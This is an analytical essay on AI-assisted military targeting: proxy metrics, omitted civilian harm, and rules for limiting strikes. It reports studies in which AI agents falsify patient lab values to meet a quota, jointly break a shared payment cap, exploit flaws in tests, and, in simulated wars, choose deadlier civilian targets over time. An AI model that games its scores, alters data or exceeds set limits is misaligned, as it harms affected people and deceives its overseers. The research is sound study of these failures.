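Missing reports can do worse than make a model optimistic. They can reverse its ranking of targets. Suppose that strikes on houses harm civilians 20 per cent of the time and strikes on open roads 5 per cent. Investigators detect only 10 per cent of the harm in houses, because roofs and rubble hide people, but 80 per cent of the harm on roads. If engineers label every strike without a confirmed report as harmless, the model will learn these risks:

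- Houses: 0.20 × 0.10 = 2 per cent
- Roads: 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 per cent

The model will rate houses as half as risky as roads, when they are four times as risky. More data of the same kind would only make it more confident in the wrong answer. Engineers could correct the error if they knew the detection rates, but estimating those would require visiting a random sample of strike sites, including those with no reported harm.

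Political effects are even harder to turn into labels. Two officers might disagree about whether a strike had weakened support for the Somali government, and both might change their minds a year later. Even if a reliable survey found that support had fallen by five points after a month with 300 strikes, it would not show which strikes were responsible. A model needs some estimate of each strike's contribution to learn which strikes to avoid.

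Neither the US nor the Israeli military has published which results, if any, it feeds back into its targeting systems. Missing casualty reports can affect software that ranks targets or predicts harm, though not a model that only recognises trucks. They can also mislead officers, who may lower a threshold because the records show many successful strikes and few civilian deaths.

AI could also help count civilian harm. Turse reports that the Civilian Protection Center has developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Such a tool might search a wider area when coordinates look wrong, or match a witness's video to a building. But the military rejected about 85 per cent of the reports in the records that Hathaway and Khan obtained, often because its own logs were incomplete. An assistant trained to imitate those decisions would also reject true reports, and would do so faster.

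## How a rising tactical score can lower strategic value

Even with records of exactly whom every strike killed, an army could damage its own cause if it judged its targeting system only by the number of targets hit. A small model, using only invented numbers, shows when this would and wouldn't happen.

### Three targeting policies

Suppose an air force carries out *N* strikes a month, and each has a chance *p* of hitting a valid target, meaning a person or object that really is what the target file says. The tactical score is the expected number of valid hits:

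*T* = *N* × *p*

Strategic value depends on four more quantities. A valid hit is worth *v* to the war's political aim. Each strike kills *h* civilians on average, and each death costs *L* through lost tips, revenge or lost allies. Every strike also costs *K* through retaliation, whether or not it harms a civilian. Then:

*S* = *N* × (*v* × *p* − *L* × *h* − *K*)

The formula expresses every term in one unit of strategic value, which no army knows how to measure. *L* covers only damage to the war effort. Civilian deaths would matter just as much morally, and the law would still restrict them, even if *L* were zero.

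Let *L* be 4 and *K* be 2. Under policy A, the air force works from a short, carefully checked list. Under policy B, it lowers the score a target needs for the software to list it, so the list grows but the average target matters less. Policy C uses the same list as B, but smaller weapons and better timing halve the deaths per strike.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes (*N*) | 20 | 100 | 100 |
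| Chance that a target is valid (*p*) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Worth of a valid hit (*v*) | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Civilian deaths per strike (*h*) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Total civilian deaths | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Tactical score (*T*) | 18 | 80 | 80 |
| Strategic value (*S*) | 100 | −200 | −40 |

Each strike under A gains 9 (10 × 0.9) and loses 2 through civilian deaths and 2 through retaliation. The net gain is 5 per strike, or 100 over 20 strikes. Each strike under B gains 3.2 and loses 5.2, a net loss of 2 per strike, or 200 over 100 strikes. An officer who saw only the tactical score would think moving from A to B had made the campaign more than four times as successful.

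Policy C kills fewer civilians per strike than Policy A, but four times as many in total. Policy C is much better than Policy B, but it still does more harm than good.

### When the ranking reverses

These results depend on *L* and *K*, the quantities on which studies of past wars disagree. The table gives the strategic value of each policy under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
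|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and strikes both cause backlash (*L* = 4, *K* = 2) | 100 | −200 | −40 |
| Only deaths cause backlash (*L* = 4, *K* = 0) | 140 | 0 | 160 |
| Only strikes cause backlash (*L* = 0, *K* = 2) | 140 | 120 | 120 |
| Neither causes backlash (*L* = 0, *K* = 0) | 180 | 320 | 320 |

If only deaths cause backlash, C becomes the best policy, and an army has a strong strategic reason to pay for more careful software. If only strikes cause backlash, which is closest to what Mukaigawara and colleagues found in Iraq, halving the deaths has no strategic benefit and the short list is best. If neither causes backlash, the tactical score ranks the policies correctly.

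Moving from A to C adds 140 units of military value, 80 strikes and 30 deaths. The move is therefore worthwhile only if

80*K* + 30*L* < 140

With *L* at 4, A is the better choice once the retaliation penalty is just over 0.25 per strike. With *K* at zero, A is better only if *L* is above about 4.7. The two estimates of how civilian deaths affected attacks in Iraq differ by a factor of about 60. If *L* were that uncertain, ranging from 0.1 to 6 for example, either policy could be better.

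*K* could be negative if strikes disrupt the enemy more than they provoke it, as some research on Pakistan and Chechnya suggests. At *K* = −1 and *L* = 4, policy C is worth 260 and policy A is worth 160.

### Goodhart's law

The tactical score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for an aim that nobody can measure directly. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put it more simply: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

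*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. Moving from A to B is an example of the strong form if deaths and strikes both cause backlash, but not if neither does.

A proxy can be wrong without being harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a score that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every option correctly, so choosing the highest score gives the best result. As people optimise an imperfect score, true quality may rise throughout, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. Critics of AI targeting therefore need to show that what a count of hits leaves out gets worse as the count rises, not just that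 the count leaves something out.

The size of the largest errors matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the measure as the goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, picking the highest scores remains useful for a long time. If huge errors are more common, the highest scores may be mostly error. For example, a taxi driver who carries dozens of militants might have more suspicious contacts than any commander, and so come near the top of a list of suspected fighters. As a rough rule when huge errors are more common, a measure with a 0.9 correlation with the goal is safe for choosing about the top half of options, but choosing the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

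*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four ways a proxy can fail, taken from work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mechanism | Why the proxy fails | Example in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is imperfectly related to the goal, so the highest scores are partly luck | The taxi driver ranks above a real commander |
| Extremal | Optimisation goes beyond the range in which the relationship held | Killing 20 bomb-makers weakens a group, but killing 500 lookouts does not |
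| Causal | The proxy and the goal occur together, but raising one does not raise the other | Strikes hit more valid targets where residents already support the government, so more hits elsewhere do not bring support |
| Adversarial | Someone manipulates the proxy | The enemy builds decoy launchers |

### Costs that the score omits

The model has three faults, and an army could correct one without correcting the others. The most obvious is that *T* omits civilian deaths and retaliation.

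*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this fault mathematically. In its example, the designer of a content-recommendation website cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. The best total is 20, with each quantity at 5. A program that maximises only revenue and engagement quality would raise both to about 7.1. If the other two fell to zero, the total would be about 14.1.

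In their simulation, the designer gains at first and loses later. They prove that, under certain conditions, any fixed objective that omits something the designer values will eventually leave the designer worse off than at the start. Two conditions matter most. Gains in one thing must eventually require losses in another, and the omitted thing must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. A targeting cell might meet the first condition because its analysts have limited time, and hours they spend adding targets to the list can't be spent checking who lives next door. Whether it meets the second again depends on *L* and *K*.

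In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) prove that an optimised agent will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out. Their result builds on a 1991 theory of employees by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Suppose that finding valid targets and protecting civilians matter equally, but the evaluation covers only finding targets. If the agent's behaviour depends half on the evaluation and half on the true goal, finding targets gets twice the weight of protecting civilians. If results also grow with the square root of effort, the agent will spend 80 per cent of its effort on finding targets, instead of the 50 per cent it would spend if it followed only the true goal.

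The overall result in this example is only about 5 per cent worse than the best possible one, but it would be 29 per cent worse if the agent's behaviour depended entirely on the evaluation. The theorem therefore shows that some distortion will occur, but not that it will be large.

A civilian casualty cut-off for each strike does not remove the fault, because it does not limit the total. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, found the same problem in a simulated customer-service department. Five AI agents could each compensate a customer up to a personal limit, and a shared cap applied to their combined payments. The agents broke the shared cap in 47 of 60 runs, which they could do without exceeding their individual limits. Under more pressure to perform, they made larger payments and checked the payment history less often. After the researchers repaired the workflow, the agents stayed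 within the cap in all 20 new runs, so better controls were enough in this case.

### Less valuable targets at the margin

The tactical score also counts every valid hit equally. This would be a flaw even if strikes did no political damage, because bombs, aircraft and analysts' hours are scarce.

Target value falls faster than the averages show. Suppose policy B consists of A's 20 strikes plus 80 new ones. A's 18 valid hits are worth 180, and B's 80 valid hits are worth 320. The new strikes therefore produce 62 valid hits worth 140, or about 2.3 each, compared with B's average of 4. They also kill 70 civilians. On average, each new strike adds 1.75 in military value but subtracts 3.5 through civilian deaths and 2 through retaliation, for a net loss of 3.75.

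B's average loss is only 2 per strike, because the 20 good strikes hide part of the damage done by the other 80. The useful question is whether the next strike is worthwhile:

*v* × *p* > *L* × *h* + *K*

At C's accuracy and death rate, a target must be worth more than 4.5 to pass this test if *K* is 2, but only more than 2 if *K* is zero. An army could pass with a very long list if it faced many valuable targets, as it might at the start of a war against a large conventional force. So the model is not an argument against large numbers of strikes in themselves.

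### Costs that arrive later

The third fault is a short time horizon. Suppose that when headquarters reviews a month's strikes, all of their military value has appeared but only a quarter of the political damage has. With *L* at 4 and *K* at 2, the full damage is 80 under A and 360 under C. Headquarters would value A at 160 and C at 230, and recommend C. Once the rest of the damage appears, A is worth 100 and C is worth −40.

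In this example, C looks better until half of the strategic damage has appeared. In Afghanistan, the rise in attacks after civilian casualties took 14 weeks to peak. Adding civilian harm to the score would not solve this problem if staff still stopped measuring the effects after a month.

A delay also makes a faulty objective harder to correct. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that people can keep a system beneficial by regularly updating its objective, but only if the system changes the world slowly enough for them to react. At 340 strikes a day, the average rate in the 2026 war with Iran, an air force would carry out more than 33,000 strikes in 14 weeks.

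### Misspecified objectives in machine learning

AI researchers call an objective misspecified when it fails to capture what its designer wants. Policy B is an example, even though all 80 hits are real. In reward hacking, a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. Recent experiments have produced both problems, mostly in language models doing office work or programming.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the model's omitted costs. El and Zou trained two small language models to win sales, votes or social media engagement from an audience simulated by another language model. They then measured harms that the training had not scored, such as false product claims. Harm rose in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

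The size of the effect varied widely. Both models' social media posts became more popular, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for one model and fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for the other. The headline comparisons for sales and elections need care because the abstract pairs a gain from one training run with a harm from another. As in the targeting model, a higher score often came with more harm, but it didn't have to.

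A model's score can rise while its performance on the task gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that if informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal model raised its score while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. It got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and improved on only four.

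An explicit performance target can have a similar effect on an AI agent. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 40 tasks in which following the rules meant missing a target. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Another 25 had a laboratory result of 10.5, just above the cut-off of 10. One model decided without evidence that these results were errors and replaced them with lower numbers, which made the patients eligible. An agent under pressure to fill a target list could similarly change data to meet a threshold.

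Nine of the 12 models broke the rules in at least a quarter of their runs. The worst did so in 62.8 per cent of its runs, and the best in none of its 80. The researchers built the tasks to create this conflict, so the percentages do not predict how often it would happen at work. But the range shows the behaviour isn't inevitable.

Thaman (2026) found in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* that 13 models exploited flaws in their tests in 0 to 13.9 per cent of runs, and that making the tests harder to exploit cut the rate by 87.7 per cent. However, models that had almost never cheated did so more often on harder tasks. Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often, and that nobody has found a fix that will hold as capabilities grow.

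Even a system that isn't an agent can learn the wrong thing. Rogero describes image models trained to detect pneumonia in chest scans. Because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, the models partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from. They did much worse on scans from unfamiliar places. Software trained on known insurgents could similarly learn to recognise the district where most of them lived.

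In all these experiments, researchers could detect the problem because they had a better measure than the score. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 programming tasks, compares how many visible and how many hidden tests a program passes. There is no comparable test for whether a strike helped to win a war, so a targeting system could have the same fault for much longer before anyone noticed.

Some people inside the US military recognise the problem. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, propose that military AI should pass an alignment test before use, partly to catch results that are "tactically effective but strategically or ethically unacceptable". They concede that how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement.

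### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the enemy does not adapt. During the Vietnam War, the United States dropped sensors into the jungles of Laos and used computers to find supply routes from their signals, but Barrett-Taylor and Wilde note that the enemy easily fooled this system. Suppose that decoys reduce the share of valid targets under policy C from 0.8 to 0.6. If analysts cannot recognise the decoys, they will still report a tactical score of 80, but the true number of valid hits is 60, and strategic value falls from −40 to −120. Tests on old data would miss this, because the enemy in that data was not reacting to the software. Adaptation can also help the attacker if fear of strikes disrupts the enemy, which would appear in the model as a lower *K*.

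Reactions may also not be proportional to the number of deaths. Suppose an ally tolerates up to 30 civilian deaths a month but closes its air bases above that number, which lowers strategic value by 200, and that the deaths have no other political effects. Policies B and C would then both be worth 120, and A would be worth 180. Cutting deaths from 80 to 40 would gain nothing, while cutting them from 40 to 29 would gain the full 200. In a village, the first death might do most of the damage. A single value of *L* would be misleading in both cases. The model also keeps *p* fixed, although losing tips would make targeting less accurate in later months.

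Finally, policy A may overstate how well commanders choose strikes without AI. American officers in Vietnam pursued body counts with very simple computers, and Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that modern computing has only accelerated a preference that armies already had. Suppose that, without the software, a staff eager for hits would carry out 40 poorly checked strikes, with *p* at 0.7, *v* at 4 and *h* at 1. With *L* at 4 and *K* at 2, the strategic value would be −128. Moving to policy B would lower it to −200, but moving to C would raise it to −40, despite more than twice as many strikes.

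## Ways to write strategic aims into a targeting system

An army that wants its targeting software to serve a political aim has to turn that aim into a rule the software or its users can apply. It could limit the expected deaths in each strike, assign a penalty to each expected death, restrict the number or kind of strikes, cap total harm, or let human advisers judge strategic worth.

To compare the rules that use numbers, suppose a month's list contains 100 lawful targets, scored in the same invented units as before.

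| Targets on the list | Number | Military worth of each strike | Expected civilian deaths in each strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders in towns | 10 | 15 | 3 |
| Commanders in open country | 10 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Lookouts at home | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Lookouts in open country | 40 | 2 | 0.1 |

The next table shows each rule's results, assuming that each civilian death sets the war effort back by 4. The last column also subtracts 2 for every strike, to represent retaliation.

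| Rule | Strikes | Expected deaths | Military worth | Net value if only deaths backfire | Net value if strikes backfire too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 expected deaths per strike | 100 | 76 | 400 | 96 | −104 |
| At most 2 expected deaths per strike | 90 | 46 | 250 | 66 | −114 |
| Penalty of 4 per expected death | 60 | 36 | 320 | 176 | 56 |
| Commanders only | 20 | 32 | 240 | 112 | 72 |
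| Cap of 30 expected deaths a month | 58 | 30 | 290 | 170 | 54 |

For the cap, staff choose the strikes with the most military worth per expected death.

### A cut-off for each strike

Armies already use civilian casualty cut-offs. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites two past US cut-offs, which the scholar Gregory McNeal pieced together from leaked documents and testimony. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike with 30 expected civilian deaths needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the cut-off for urban strikes was reportedly 35. These were internal rules about who had to approve a strike, not legal limits.

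A cut-off needs only an estimate of who is near the target, which is less information than any other numerical rule needs. Software can help with this estimate. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Palantir tool that searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. It always checks the global no-strike list, but the customer chooses the other data, the radius and the number of checks. With a radius of 200 metres, the tool would miss a hospital 210 metres away, even if the planned bomb could damage it.

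The estimate also includes only the people whom staff recognise as civilians, so a cut-off does not protect a civilian who is mistaken for the target. In August 2021 a US drone strike killed an aid worker in Kabul and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military believed the aid worker had loaded explosives into his car, but he had loaded water jugs.

The main weakness of a cut-off is that it limits the harm from each strike but not the total. In the example, every strike stays within a limit of five, yet together they kill 76 people. Staff could also get round the limit by splitting an attack on three houses, each with four civilians inside, into three strikes.

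Lowering the limit on civilian deaths per strike can make the choice of targets worse. A limit of two rules out strikes on the commanders in towns, which are worth 15 each and would kill three civilians. It still allows strikes on 40 lookouts at home, which are worth only 2 each and would kill one civilian. A very low limit can also be slow to apply. David Deptula, a retired general, said planners told him in 2015 that approval for a target in Syria could take over 45 days, because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed.

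In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the Israeli law lecturer Yahli Shereshevsky (2026) suggests a stricter version, in which the law could presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if the expected harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky acknowledges that such a rule might encourage the defending side to hide its forces among civilians.

For some objects, the right cut-off is zero. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* proposes pass/fail tests to ensure that targeting software never recommends a strike where a protected emblem, such as a red cross or red crescent, is present. A military could adopt these tests without knowing anything about backlash. However, an enemy could misuse the emblems, and the tests would not have helped the family in Kabul.

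### A price for each expected death

Under the second option, the software subtracts a penalty for each expected death from a strike's military worth and recommends the strike only if the result is positive. This avoids the crude trade-off of a strict cut-off. With a penalty of 4 per expected death, strikes on commanders in towns pass (15 − 12 = 3), while strikes on lookouts at home fail (2 − 4 = −2).

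No study establishes how much weight the software should give civilian deaths, although an army may not need an exact figure. In the example, any weight between 2 and 5 produces the same list of 60 strikes. Below 2, the software would also recommend striking the 40 lookouts at home, and above 5 it would stop recommending strikes on the commanders in towns. But the two estimates of how civilian deaths affected attacks in Iraq differ by a factor of about 60, far more than the 2.5-fold range between 2 and 5. An army would also have to measure the killing of commanders, the loss of tips and the anger of allies in the same unit.

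If the software gives civilian deaths the wrong weight, the error affects every strike it assesses. An adviser who gives too little weight to an ally's patience may misjudge one raid, but software with the same error would repeat it all month. The right weight also changes over time. One more death might do little strategic harm in an ordinary week but a great deal just before an allied parliament votes on whether to keep its air bases open.

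The rule also favours targets whose risk to civilians the software underestimates. Suppose a strike on any of the 40 lookouts at home would kill one civilian, but the software wrongly estimates 0.3 deaths for ten of them. With a weight of 4 per expected death, it would approve only those ten. The strikes would kill ten civilians rather than the three that staff expected.

A penalty for each civilian death also doesn't cap the number of deaths. At a penalty of 4 per death, a target worth 401 would justify killing 100 civilians, so the army would still need separate legal limits.

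### Fewer strikes, or only important ones

If insurgents retaliate for strikes whether or not civilians die, as Mukaigawara and colleagues' results from Iraq suggest, neither a cut-off nor a penalty for civilian deaths addresses the main source of retaliation. An army could instead limit how often it strikes or use the software only against important targets. In the example, attacking only commanders gives the best result if strikes backfire even when no civilians die. If they don't, the army gives up 40 strikes on lookouts in open country that would cause almost no civilian harm.

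Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany support a similar restriction for a different reason. The laws of war allow attacks on enemy forces but do not require them, and armies have usually left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find them all. Shereshevsky contrasts a human team that identifies 100 targets a year with software that generates 50 a day. With such software, an army could cause much more destruction without breaking any rule. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software.

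To limit the tempo of strikes, an army must know how much retaliation a typical strike provokes and which targets matter. If strikes disrupt the enemy more than they provoke it, the limit does harm. Staff under pressure might also get around the limit by calling a lookout a commander, or by replacing several small bombs with one large one. A fixed number of strikes suits some wars much better than others. Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them far from civilians. A sensible limit would therefore exempt urgent strikes to protect troops or stop missile launches, but officers could then call too many strikes urgent.

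### A cap on total harm

A cap on total harm directly addresses the failure of the cut-off. The army sets a maximum number of civilian deaths for a month or a campaign. When the running total reaches that number, strikes that rely on the software stop until someone has reviewed the causes.

Hudson takes a similar idea from software engineering. Under an "error budget", engineers stop releasing new versions of an online service once its failures exceed an agreed level, and resume when they have fixed the problem. Hudson wants an army to suspend its targeting software on a different trigger, credible evidence of grave harm in a single incident. Independent reviewers would then examine the data and the approvals, and the army would explain publicly what part the system played. An army could use both triggers, since a cap might miss one terrible error and an incident rule might miss 80 separate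 deaths.

A cap on expected deaths implicitly weighs deaths against military worth. With a cap of 30 in the example, staff would first strike the 50 targets in open country, with six expected deaths in total, and then eight of the ten commanders in towns, with three expected deaths each. That reaches the cap, so they would forgo the next commander, who is worth 15, or 5 per expected death. A tighter or looser cap could imply a different rate.

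Staff can choose this well only if they see the whole list in advance. If the targets arrived in random order and the air force struck each one, it would reach the cap after about 39 strikes. These would be worth about 156, just over half of the 290 in the table.

Counting civilian deaths is a harder problem, because official counts are late and incomplete. If only 27 of every 100 deaths reached the official record, about 110 civilians would die before the recorded total reached 30. The army could add up the estimates staff make before each strike, which are available immediately, and correct them as investigations finish. It would also need independent investigators, because officers who could lose their targeting software by finding civilian deaths have a reason not to look for them. The enemy would have a reason to exaggerate the number of deaths.

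Even a justified pause in using the software could do harm if commanders kept striking with older methods that killed more people per strike. The reviewers would have to compare the software with whatever commanders would use instead.

### Leaving the question to people

The remaining option is to let software find and describe targets, apply the legal limits, and leave people to judge each target's strategic value. Summers notes that British doctrine already separates the legal adviser's "could we" from the policy adviser's "should we?"

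The legal adviser's work takes time. ICRC (2021), an International Committee of the Red Cross blog post, lists typical questions, such as whether the expected harm would be excessive and what staff could do to reduce it. When time permits, the adviser may review the intelligence on a target and recommend precautions. The policy adviser's answer may depend on facts that aren't in any database, such as what a minister promised an ally last week.

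A pilot may have to answer both questions in minutes. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, later a US brigadier general, was flying over an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from a town. Cantwell told Air & Space Forces Magazine that bombing the buildings would have been lawful. But the fire was not killing anyone, more suitable support was nearby and the bombs would have destroyed neighbouring houses, so he and his wingman did not bomb them. A gunship dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later. A program could have made the same choice if someone had foreseen the situation and entered all those facts.

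Summers argues that armies cannot keep their present oversight while targeting at machine speed, and should redesign it. Before fully integrating the software, allied governments would agree which judgements must stay human. They would then use the same technology to improve oversight. For example, a program could show a policy adviser every strike near a particular town that month, which a single target file would not.

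Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual US defence bill to keep authority over lethal force with humans (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, find that Congress's efforts still leave important gaps in protecting civilians. Human authority alone does not ensure that anyone has asked the policy adviser's question.

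### Cheaper prediction and scarcer judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give the best-known argument for this division of labour. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a truck carries rockets. Judgement means deciding how much each possible result matters. Because a decision needs both, judgement becomes more valuable as software makes prediction easier. Software that produces ten times as many possible targets, for example, creates ten times as many decisions about whether a strike is worthwhile.

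A machine can apply a judgement to every case if someone can specify it in advance, for example as a penalty per death. Goldfarb and Lindsay think this works best in areas such as logistics, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. They class targeting errors as a risk of automating when the goal is clear but the data are poor. They expect people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, where the data are poor and the judgement is difficult. The policy adviser's question belongs with strategy, even though it concerns a single target.

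Their later journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021), concludes that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. But militaries may not supply more human judgment even if it becomes more valuable. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, warns that fast recommendations leave less time to deliberate, so human judgment may become a procedure. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September raised a similar concern.

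The 20-second reviews reported for Lavender would leave no time for the policy adviser's question. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably incorrect, and attributes the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted.

How long advisers can spend on each target depends partly on how many advisers an army assigns. At half an hour per target, 50 targets a day would take 25 hours of work, which would need four advisers on eight-hour shifts. The 340 a day struck in Iran would need 22. If software really lets 20 people do the targeting work of 2,000, an army could spare that many. But each adviser would see only about 15 of the day's targets, so someone would still have to judge the combined effect of all the strikes.

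Experiments give some reason to doubt that officers simply obey machines. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, participants distrusted the machine's advice (algorithm aversion), especially when expected collateral damage was high. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this distrust. Shereshevsky, describing what appears to be the same research, adds that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

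Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to identify targets, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately than did 702 members of the public from nine countries. Distrusting a system can be as dangerous as obeying it. In 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that result and shot the plane down.

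These findings weaken the claim that human approval is always a rubber stamp. But they don't show how an officer treats the 200th recommendation of a night shift after the first 199 seemed right. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate. The cadets were also judging what a target was, not whether destroying it would help win a war.

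Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to attack judgement through disinformation and moral controversy. If an enemy knew that a policy adviser feared angering a certain ally, it could fake evidence of civilian deaths to stop a useful strike. Software that assigns a fixed penalty to each death could be fooled the same way if it took its casualty reports from the same sources.

### How language models chose targets

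Some armies now want language models to suggest whole courses of action, which is closer to a policy adviser's job. Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how three public models chose targets in a simulated air war. Each model played 30 runs, and in each run it controlled six invented nations for 14 turns. Each nation chose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy and 15 kinds of strike. Five kinds hit military targets, five hit dual-use sites such as ports and power plants, and five hit civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

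Drinkall assigned every dual-use and civilian target a number of deaths, averaged from three real incidents. The numbers range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The last column gives the average number of deaths for the strikes each model chose in turns 1–4 and in turns 10–14.

| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian-target strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Assigned deaths per strike, early and late |
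|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9, then 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4, then 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5, then 23.3 |

All three models sometimes attacked places that the laws of war protect, and all three moved towards deadlier targets as the crisis went on, with the average across models rising from 16.5 to 27.7 deaths per strike. A test based on a single recommendation would miss this drift. Strikes on civilian sites varied little with the region in which Drinkall set the crisis, but a lot with the model used. Drinkall therefore argues that an army buying a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept.

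The percentages do not predict what models would do in a real headquarters. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and no human players took the test for comparison. Six nations could make 252 choices in a run, so even 3.47 strikes on civilian sites is a small share. The models tested are also old, and they did not include Claude or Grok, the language models reported to be in Maven.

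The results also illustrate the limits of a cut-off on deaths per strike. A rule against strikes with more than 30 assigned deaths would have blocked every civilian target in the simulation but no dual-use target. GPT-4o made about 17 dual-use strikes per run, at 5 to 30 assigned deaths each, so these strikes could still have killed between about 84 and 505 people per run.

A different kind of test could show an army how a model weighs civilian lives against other aims. *The Prompt War* (2025) gives models invented decisions about military intervention and varies seven factors, including civilian casualties, the probability of victory and public support at home. The results might show, for example, that a model accepts 5,000 more deaths only when the chance of victory rises by ten percentage points. Putting the same questions to commanders would show whether the model's priorities match theirs.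 Browne and Bailey, whose proposed alignment test addresses similar questions, suggest setting thresholds, such as requiring that a system never break certain limits during extensive testing.

### Learning the missing numbers

A military could estimate some of the harms its targeting system leaves out by using data from strikes it would carry out anyway. Mukaigawara and colleagues have published free software for the method they used on Iraq. The method works only if past practice varied. If an air force never carried out fewer than 300 strikes a day, its records provide little evidence about the effects of carrying out 50.

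Targeting software could also allow a cleaner version of the natural experiment that rounding created in Vietnam. If staff strike targets that score at least 7 out of 10, a target at 7.01 should be almost identical to one at 6.99 apart from the strike. The army would need to store the exact scores, keep files on the targets it rejected, and track attacks, tips and opinion around both groups for perhaps a year. It would learn the effects of striking borderline targets, which are the ones a limit on low-value strikes would remove.

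Detecting small effects would take a lot of data. If districts average ten attacks a fortnight, with a standard deviation of ten, researchers would need about 1,570 district-fortnights in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average increase of one attack per fortnight. They would need about 63 in each group to detect an increase of five.

Deliberate experiments would give clearer answers, but an army must not kill people to collect data. Every attack needs a military purpose apart from the experiment, and people living near a target cannot consent to the study. One defensible principle is that an experiment may remove strikes or add precautions, but never add strikes or remove precautions. If an air force had 40 equally justified low-value targets and enough aircraft for only 20, a lottery could decide which to leave alone, as long as planners had not added targets to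 the list to enlarge the sample.

The law requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, so a commander could not withhold a useful check from half the units just to create a comparison group for an experiment. But if there were only enough trained reviewers for a few units at first, choosing those units by lot would be fair and would provide a comparison group. Researchers outside the chain of command should be able to stop the study. They would also have to protect the villagers they interview, since insurgents may punish people who talk to strangers.

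### Harm that would never backfire

Better numbers would not cure a more basic fault in an objective that counts only backlash. It would permit harm wherever none is expected.

Suppose the software learns to assign a penalty of 4 to a civilian death in a city full of journalists and 0.5 to one in a remote village without telephones. If two targets were equally useful, it would rank a strike that killed seven villagers (a penalty of 3.5) above one that killed a single city resident. The more isolated or frightened a community was, the less protection it would get. Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell after villages in Chechnya were shelled. If that held elsewhere, the software might even count shelling a village as a benefit.

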